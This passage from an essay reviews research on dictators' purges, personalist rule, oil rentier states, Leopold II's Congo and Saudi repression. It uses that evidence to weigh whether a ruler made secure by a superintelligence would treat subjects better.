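In the 137-country study, democratization tended to increase repression, especially political restrictions, perhaps because rulers who are losing control feel threatened. Davenport and Appel, however, find that democratization helps to reduce and end periods of repression. These findings can both be true if the transition is dangerous while it is under way but leaves later leaders dependent on more people.

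### Purges by dictators who feel safe

A frightened dictator has the most reason to get rid of powerful generals, but trying to do so may provoke them into a coup. In Uganda, President Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin. Amin still had the support of most of the army, and he overthrew Obote in 1971. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) argues that dictators therefore wait to purge powerful generals until a coup would probably fail.

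Her model has two periods. The elite, meaning the officers and officials who could remove the dictator, would succeed in a coup with probability p₁ today and p₂ later. A purge of size c lowers the later probability to p₂/(1 + c), but takes time to work, so the elite can still strike today. It will put up with the purge as long as waiting leaves its chances no worse:

p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁, which means c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1

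Suppose the elite's chance of success is 10% today but would recover to 40%. The dictator can choose c = 3, which keeps the later chance at 10%. If today's chance were 30%, he could choose at most c = 1/3.

By weakening the elite, the purge also reduces how much the dictator must share with it to prevent a coup. Suppose a successful coup would give the elite 80% of the country's resources, and the fighting would destroy the rest. Without a purge, the dictator must later offer the elite 0.8 × 40%, or 32% of resources. After the larger purge, he needs to offer only 8%.

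Sudduth tested the theory on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She used news reports to record whether each leader had dismissed, demoted or otherwise removed potentially disloyal military or security officials in each year. Leaders carried out such purges in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in her data, or one in ten.

She expected dictators who had taken power in a coup to be unusually safe at first, because the coup had just shown how many armed men supported them. The data supported this. These dictators were less likely than others to fall to another coup in their first three years, and more likely to purge during roughly their first six. Many of the people they purged had helped them take power. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry dismissed three fellow conspirators within months of his 1969 coup, and when one of them tried to overthrow him, other officers refused to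 join.

Sudduth also compared each leader's estimated coup risk with what was normal for that country. Her odds ratio for purging higher-ranking people is about 0.0001 for a one-unit rise in risk, where one unit is the difference between no risk and certainty. This implies that the odds of such a purge fall by about 9% if risk rises by one percentage point, and rise by about 20% if risk falls by two points. That is a noticeable effect, given that a typical leader's estimated risk was never more than about 2.5% a year.

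The comparison is not fully independent of the earlier result, because Sudduth's estimates of coup risk depend partly on how leaders came to power and how long they had ruled. Early purges may also have prevented coups, which would make the leaders who purged look safe. She assumes that purges take time to weaken the elite, but they may sometimes work faster.

A purge is not always an atrocity. Sudduth notes that killing large numbers of officials is very rare, and Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may fail to distinguish purges from ordinary reshuffles. Sudduth's findings show that dictators take advantage of weak rivals, but not how they treat people who could never have been rivals.

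More importantly for Herd, the dictators in this theory are safe for now but purge out of fear, because they expect that safety to end.

### When one person controls the regime

*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how dictatorships treat ordinary people. Frantz and colleagues used a scale to measure how far each dictatorship had concentrated power in its leader, rather than just separating personal dictatorships from the rest. As leaders gathered more power, repression increased and respect for human rights declined.

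Dictators with more personal power also seem safer in some respects. Grundholm (2020), in *Taking it personal?*, notes that researchers have linked personal rule to fewer coups. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* finds that rulers with personal control of the security forces face fewer uprisings but repress more. We would expect them to repress less if being harder to remove made rulers relax.

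Fear may still be part of the explanation. Surviving a coup attempt often leads a dictator to take more power for himself, and the same scare could make him more brutal. Personal rule and repression would then increase together without either causing the other. A ruler who has removed everyone able to restrain him may also have made more enemies who want him dead.

Personal rule also affects the economy. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared growth under different governments using eight sets of income figures, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personal rule. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personal dictatorships. Dictatorships with stronger institutions did about as well as democracies. Blattman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to some mixture of low private investment,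 poor public services and conflict.

The selectorate theory would explain the poor services by the small number of people a personal ruler has to please. Olson's theory is also consistent with the result. He thought people would invest only if they trusted the ruler not to seize their property later, and an absolute ruler cannot make a binding promise because no court can enforce it against him. Any promise by a post-scarcity ruler to treat people well would have the same problem.

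### One king in two countries

Comparing different rulers always risks confusing the effects of their circumstances with those of their personalities. The case of Leopold II, cousin_it's example, avoids part of this problem because he ruled two countries at once, as king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and as personal owner of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment.

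In Belgium, Leopold inherited a constitutional monarchy. He twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he still needed broad support. Bueno de Mesquita credits him with good policies there and says that Belgians revered him. In the Congo, Leopold needed the support only of the men who ran the colony for him. They earned commissions, and their soldiers, who had to account for every bullet, cut off people's hands to prove they had not wasted any. Some estimates put the deaths as high as 10 million. Bueno de Mesquita writes in *Dateline Congo* that Leopold invested virtually nothing in improving life there.

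Racism could also explain Leopold's misrule. Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu, who was the same race as his subjects but also relied on a small coalition and robbed the country. This suggests that racism was not necessary for misrule, but Leopold might still have treated a white population better, even with the same absolute power. The two Congolese regimes were also not independent cases, since Mobutu ruled a country that Leopold and later colonial governments had shaped.

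This case is most useful for the question of security because Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so whatever sense of safety he had was the same in ruling each. He had a throne, a fortune and a safe home in Belgium, and he never visited the Congo. Neither that sense of safety nor more than twenty years of owning the colony made him kind to the Congolese. He gave up the colony in 1908 because foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament forced him to.

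Herd replies that the abuse came from the rubber trade, and a post-scarcity ruler would have no use for rubber. He is probably right about the motive. Van Beurden writes that one of Leopold's great desires was a large and profitable colony like the Dutch East Indies. But Leopold was already rich enough to satisfy any ordinary need. Herd's reply works only if a superintelligence ends the desire for more, or satisfies it without using anything that belongs to the ruler's subjects.

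cousin_it's answer is that people can fare just as badly when nobody wants their labour. The early United States did not need Native Americans to work for it and still drove them off their land. Herd says that this, too, was a conflict over resources.

Leopold's agents had some interest in keeping enough people alive to collect rubber, though they served it badly, whereas American settlers had no such interest in the people whose land they wanted. Like those people, a post-scarcity ruler's subjects would be useless to the ruler but would still occupy space and use materials. The ruler could easily spare both, but would have to care about the subjects at least a little to do so.

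### Rulers who inherited power

Leopold inherited his throne, which matters because struggles for power may favour ruthless people. Suppose 2% of people are ruthless and each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to win such a struggle. About 17% of the winners would then be ruthless. If cruel rulers are common among the winners, that may be because ruthless people tend to win rather than because power changed them. Heirs are a better test of what power does to people, because only about 2% of them would be ruthless to begin with.

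History doesn't suggest that secure hereditary rulers became generous. Olson argues that a king who expects his children to succeed him will care more about the distant future, and that a clear line of succession prevents a struggle for power when a ruler dies. Yet his main examples of rulers who taxed as much as they could, the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain, were hereditary. He also writes that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has always respected its subjects' property and contracts. Kings had expensive wars to fight, so either greed or fear could explain the heavy taxes.

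Herd discusses the landowners of imperial Russia, another group mostly born to power. He thinks they exploited their serfs out of selfishness and were rarely sadistic, and that some of the worst abuse occurred when a landowner faced financial ruin. That would fit the idea that insecurity makes people crueler. But he also says that most nobles did not ease their serfs' burdens, even though doing so would have meant giving up relatively little comfort. The example is weak evidence for either side, since Herd says his knowledge of the period comes entirely from asking AI models.

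Rulers who inherit power still have rivals, often in their own families. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* mentions Kim Jong Un, who executed his uncle in 2013, and King Salman of Saudi Arabia, who dismissed his crown prince, Muhammad bin Nayef, in 2017. Both had inherited power. Heirs like these are less likely than usurpers to have been selected for ruthlessness, but they still feel threatened.

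Sudduth's data also help to separate the effect of security from that of selection. Dictators who seized power in coups purged more than others, but the difference fades after about six years. It should last throughout their reigns if they purged more simply because they were violent people. Dictators who came to power by other means purged least at the start, when they were most at risk of a coup, and purged more as they became safer. So the link between safety and purging is not confined to dictators who took power in coups.

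This does not rule out differences in character. Leaders who had already purged several times were more likely to purge again, which is what we would expect if some leaders were more ruthless than others. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, argue that a dictator's choice of victims after a coup depends on what the dictator stands to gain or lose, but some dictators may be more willing than others to act on the same calculation.

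### Whether partial safety points in any direction

Herd's strongest objection to this is the one he made to cousin_it, that no past ruler was ever secure. He concludes that historical rulers offer only indirect evidence about a secure one.

Nobody has observed a ruler beyond scarcity and threat. But if safety makes rulers kinder by degrees, then somewhat safer rulers should be somewhat kinder, and whether they are seems to depend on why they are safe. A ruler may face few threats because few people want to remove him, or because nobody can. Governments that face little opposition tend to repress less. But dictators whose opponents are weak tend to purge more, and those who personally control the security forces tend to repress more. An obedient superintelligence would make a ruler impossible to remove, whether or not anyone was content with his rule.

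Herd could still argue that the trend reverses when safety becomes complete. In Maner and Mead's experiments, after all, leaders stopped sabotaging talented people once their position was fixed. Sudduth's model even supports him on this point. A purge costs the dictator some effort, k, and is worthwhile only if

0.8 × (p₂ − p₁) ≥ k

where 0.8 is again the share of resources that survives a coup. With k at 0.05, a dictator who faces a 10% chance of a successful coup now and 40% later will purge, since 0.24 is more than 0.05. If the chances are 2% now and 5% later, he will not bother, since 0.024 is less than 0.05. A ruler whom nobody could ever overthrow would have no reason at all to purge anyone.

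In the same model, such a ruler must pay the elite 0.8 × 0, or nothing, to keep it from rebelling. His generals would be safe from purges, but they and everyone else would receive only what he wanted to give them, and neither Sudduth's theory nor Bueno de Mesquita's covers what a ruler wants to give. Oil has given some rulers some of this independence, because they can pay for an army without taxing the people it controls.

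## How rulers behave when oil makes them rich

Political scientists call a government that lives on this kind of income a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) uses the usual definition, taken from Hazem Beblawi, in which foreigners pay the money, it goes straight to the state, and only a few people do the work that earns it. Oil sales have at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Libya.

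Unlike Olson's stationary bandit, an oil ruler depends little on what his subjects produce. Suppose a crackdown reduces a country's tax receipts by 6%. A ruler who gets all his revenue from taxes loses 6% of his revenue, one who gets 90% from oil loses 0.6%, and one who gets everything from oil loses nothing. A post-scarcity ruler would be like the last one, with a superintelligence instead of an oil field.

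### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Ross studied 113 countries over the period 1971 to 1997, rating each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He tested whether reliance on oil exports predicted a country's rating five years later. He allowed for its earlier rating, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich Western countries. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. Farm exports had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them or to private firms.

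Low taxes seem to be part of the explanation. Governments that got 10 percentage points more of their revenue from taxes on things like income and sales scored 0.2 points higher, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, but that explained only about 6% of the effect.

A footnote in the article reports that when Ross compared each country with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. This is a serious problem, because oil may just happen to lie under countries that would have been autocratic anyway. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) pursued this objection with data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic.

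Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* by splitting the same data into periods. The table shows a country's chance of becoming a democracy in a given year, by the value of the oil and gas it produced per person.

| Period | Under $100 | At least $100 | At least $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

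Oil made no difference to how long autocracies lasted until about 1980. Andersen and Ross think this is because a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the industry or forced better terms. Based on the rates after 1980, an autocracy with little oil had about a 44% chance of lasting from 1981 through 2002, while a major oil producer had about an 85% chance. Andersen and Ross also found the difference when they compared each country with itself over time, which answers much of Haber and Menaldo's objection.

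Discoveries of giant oil fields also made individual leaders less likely to lose office, but only in less democratic countries. This finding comes from a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, described in the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing*.

Oil does not always weaken democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries with similar ones that had no oil shock. In the long run, oil harmed democracy in most of the 12, but not where democracy was already strong. Norway, for example, became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Oil seems to entrench rulers who already face few limits, and it has not made them more willing to accept new limits.

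### Repression that costs no revenue

In *A political economy of human rights*, DeMeritt and Young (2013) examined whether oil makes governments more violent towards their own people, which is a separate question from whether they hold elections. They argue that repression normally costs a ruler money, because people who are imprisoned or killed pay no tax and frightened citizens pay less willingly. In their account, oil income removes much of that cost.

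One study scored 141 countries from 0 to 8 for killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment between 1977 and 1999, with higher scores meaning more abuse. Countries that earned more than a third of their export revenue from fuel were 5.8 percentage points less likely to score 2, a fairly mild score, and 6.2 points more likely to score 4. Across all scores, this raised the average by about a third of a point. The effect was larger for the very richest producers. Moving from the lowest to the highest oil and gas income per person reduced the chance of scoring 2 by 21 percentage points and raised the chance of scoring 5 by 17.

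DeMeritt and Young also controlled for how insecure each leader's job was, which bears directly on Herd's view that fear causes most cruelty. Insecure leaders generally repressed more, but this effect was statistically significant in only two of the six main models, while the effect of oil was significant in all six. This suggests that a ruler who stops needing his subjects' money becomes more dangerous to them even if his job is no less secure. It doesn't show that oil matters more than fear, because statistical significance doesn't measure the size of an effect.

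The study mostly compares countries with one another, so it has the same weakness as Ross's original test. When the researchers controlled for whether a country was in the Middle East or North Africa, oil and gas income remained significant for only one of their three measures of repression, although being an oil exporter remained significant for all three.

Oil had its strongest effects in the middle of the scale. DeMeritt and Young suggest that oil rulers hold back from the worst violence because it might provoke a revolt later. If so, fear of their subjects restrains them, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would lack that restraint.

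### Oil money in foreign banks

Some of the money never reaches the public. Sani Abacha, who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998, embezzled between $2 billion and $4 billion and hid it in at least twelve jurisdictions. *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017) estimates how common this is. The researchers used confidential quarterly records of bank deposits in 17 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from 1977 to 2010. No single ruler controls the world price of oil, so they looked at what happened to deposits after the price changed.

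When the oil price doubled, deposits in tax havens belonging to oil-rich autocracies rose by 22%, an increase worth nearly 1.5% of GDP. The doubling also raised the GDP of oil-rich countries by about 10%, so roughly 15% of the windfall went offshore. Oil-rich countries that were not autocracies showed no such increase in deposits. The records identify depositors only by country, so some of the deposits may belong to companies or ordinary savers rather than rulers, though the researchers think this is a much less likely explanation for the pattern. The true share could be higher than 15%, because bank deposits make up only about a quarter of the wealth in havens, and the main estimate leaves out money held through shell companies in other havens.

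Deposits from autocracies, especially oil-rich ones, also began to rise a few quarters before elections. This is some of the best evidence for Herd's claim that even rich autocrats have been insecure, since a secret account abroad is most useful to someone who might have to flee. A post-scarcity ruler would have no reason to hide money, but that wouldn't remove the wish to keep it.

### What citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive

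The Gulf monarchies are probably the optimist's best example. Their citizens generally pay no income tax on wages and receive free schooling and health care. Many also get cheap electricity, help with housing and secure government jobs. The rulers could keep far more for themselves and still pay for an army.

This generosity might be meant to prevent unrest. Ross cites researchers who argue that Saudi Arabia used oil money for programmes that reduced pressure for democracy, and that the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to local merchants. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced roughly $130 billion of spending on things like housing, wages and benefits. The timing suggests he was worried, although it doesn't rule out goodwill.

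A ruler who cares about his citizens and one who only fears them might spend oil money in much the same way. To tell them apart, we need to look at how each treats people whose discontent poses little danger to him.

### Workers whom the state can deport

Migrant workers come close to this. They make up most of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and the Saudi rights group ALQST (2026) estimates that 14 million live in Saudi Arabia. They cannot vote or join the ruling circle, and the state can deport them if they protest. Under the sponsorship system, or *kafala*, a worker's right to live in the country depends on an employer, so someone who leaves an abusive job may become an illegal resident.

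Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* reports that migrant workers there, including domestic workers, are still bound by this system and face abuse, exploitation and mass deportations. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Saudi Arabia* describes wage theft and gruesome deaths among these workers. The government has reformed its labour rules over several years, but ALQST concludes that the reforms left millions of exploited workers little better off. MENA Rights Group's *Saudi Arabia*, a submission by several organisations to the UN's committee on racial discrimination, notes that the committee has also raised concerns about the kingdom's treatment of stateless people and Shia Muslims.

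Saudi Arabia can afford to pay the 14 million workers more. Giving each an extra $1,000 a year would cost $14 billion, about a tenth of what the king promised his citizens in 2011. Qatar has gone further than Saudi Arabia in law. In 2020 it dropped the rule that workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs, and it later introduced a minimum wage for all nationalities. But it did so under heavy foreign criticism before the 2022 football World Cup, much as Leopold gave up the Congo under pressure from abroad.

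Private employers commit much of the abuse, and many migrants come because they can earn more than at home. Herd's reply about Leopold's rubber applies here too, since a ruler with a superintelligence would not need cheap labour. But such a ruler would also lose the main reason for letting the migrants stay. The Gulf's rulers can afford to be generous to both citizens and migrants but have mostly been generous to citizens, which fits the earlier worry that a ruler may care about some groups and not others.

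### New freedoms and record executions in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has become much freer socially while Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince, has gained power. The government curbed the religious police in 2016, reopened cinemas and let women drive in 2018, and let adult women travel without a male guardian's permission in 2019. Taken alone, these changes might suggest that a rich and increasingly dominant ruler was becoming more tolerant.

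Yet the authorities would not let people demand that women be allowed to drive, even though they were willing to allow it. A few weeks before the driving ban ended, they arrested several women who had campaigned against it.

Since then, the state has executed more people than ever. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia record number of executions in 2025* (2026) counts at least 356 executions in 2025, nearly one a day, up from the previous record of 345 in 2024. The state executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser in June 2025. According to Amnesty's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025*, at least two of the men executed had allegedly committed their crimes as children. ALQST reports another such execution, of 29-year-old Jawad Qureiris, on 14 November 2026.

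The authorities also released dozens of people serving long sentences. ALQST's *Still Not Free* says they remain under severe restrictions, including travel bans, and that many other prisoners of conscience are still in detention or face new charges. *Saudi Arabia 2025*, by the European Saudi Organisation for Human Rights (ESOHR), notes that the death penalty has steadily expanded while officials have talked of "unprecedented reforms".

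Saudi rulers have given people somewhat more of what Welzel's index calls choice, but no more of what it calls voice. Letting women drive takes no power away from the crown prince, whereas letting people criticize him might. A ruler can therefore become more tolerant without becoming more restrained in using power. A post-scarcity ruler could likewise let everyone live as they pleased and still imprison anyone who complained.

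Fear may explain why the state punishes critics, but it does not easily explain all the executions. Amnesty reports that many were for drug offences, often by foreign nationals, who posed little threat to the monarchy. The authorities may believe that these executions protect the public, in which case making the ruler safer would not stop the executions.

The new freedoms also have an economic purpose. The government wants an economy that can survive without oil, so it needs more women in work, as well as tourists and foreign investors. If that is the main reason for the social reforms, they came about partly because the government expected its oil wealth to end, and a ruler whose wealth was permanent would not have the same incentive.

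### The values of oil-rich publics

The World Values Survey suggests that Gulf citizens are not among the most tolerant people in the world, although they should be if material security alone made people tolerant. On the cultural maps that Inglehart and Welzel developed from the survey, Kuwait and Qatar appear among much poorer Muslim-majority countries, far from the European countries whose incomes they match or exceed.

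Ross quotes Inglehart as writing that if wealth automatically produced democracy, "then Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies". In Inglehart's account, economic development usually changes people by bringing more education and more specialized jobs. Workers get used to thinking for themselves, and their skills give them bargaining power against elites. A government that sells oil can hand out income without people having to develop the knowledge and contacts that Welzel counts, along with income, as action resources.

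Religion could also explain much of the gap, since Welzel found lower scores in countries with a Muslim heritage than in equally developed Protestant ones. Oil and Islam have a correlation of 0.44 in Ross's data, so their effects are hard to separate. Norway has plenty of oil and very liberal values, but it was already Protestant, well educated and democratic when it found the oil.

Inglehart's explanation defends his theory but weakens the optimist's case. It implies that people become more liberal through the skills and independence that usually come with getting rich, and much less through wealth itself. A superintelligence would provide wealth without requiring anyone to learn a skill or cooperate with strangers. If the ruler made everyone rich in this way, the subjects might come to resemble the citizens of an oil state more than those of Sweden. They would then be less likely to learn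 to value one another's freedom, and the ruler would be less likely to pick up this value from them.

### When the oil starts to run out

No oil ruler has been as safe as Herd's ruler would be. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and drove its ruling family into exile for months. Gulf kings have ambitious relatives, the price of oil can fall by half within a year, and the oil will not last. The Gulf is therefore an imperfect test of how a ruler with nothing to fear behaves.

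If plenty makes rulers kinder and insecurity makes them crueler, they should treat people worse as the oil money runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production per person to twenty years after it. It measured democracy on an index from 0 to 1 and adjusted for the general trend among these countries.

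Before the peak, the countries' scores followed this trend. Afterwards they began to rise, and 15 years later they were about 0.09 above the trend. The gain was about 0.13 for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 0.20 for the larger producers among them, although there were only six of those. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP over ten years, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Killings and torture by the state stayed about the same for ten years and then fell sharply.

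Something else that happened around the time of each peak may explain the improvement, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. The improvement may also have come from new leaders or stronger opposition, so it doesn't show that any ruler became a better person. But people gained more freedom as their rulers came to depend on them more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if losing wealth and security generally made governments harsher.

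### Equatorial Guinea

Other oil autocrats have given their people far less than the Gulf monarchs. Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle, more than fifteen years before the country began producing oil on a large scale. Oil gave the small country one of the highest average incomes in Africa, but much of the population still lacked clean water and decent health care. Obiang's son, the vice-president, collected mansions and sports cars. A French court convicted him of embezzlement in 2017, and France's highest court of appeal upheld the conviction in 2021.

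Obiang is a useful case because he ruled both before and after the oil money arrived. He had decades to become more generous, and helping a population of well under two million would have taken only part of the income. He did face danger, since foreign mercenaries plotted to overthrow him in 2004. But fear of a coup does not explain the sports cars, and spending more on hospitals might have made him safer.

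The difference between Obiang and the Gulf monarchs could come from character, since winning power by force may select for ruthless people, or from circumstance. Gulf monarchs inherited ties to large families and merchants who expected a share of the money, while Obiang relied on a small circle of relatives and officers, which selectorate theory would expect to make him less generous to everyone else. Comparing a few countries cannot show which mattered more. Under either explanation, how their subjects fared depended on whom the ruler cared about or needed, and oil money did not make Obiang care about more people.
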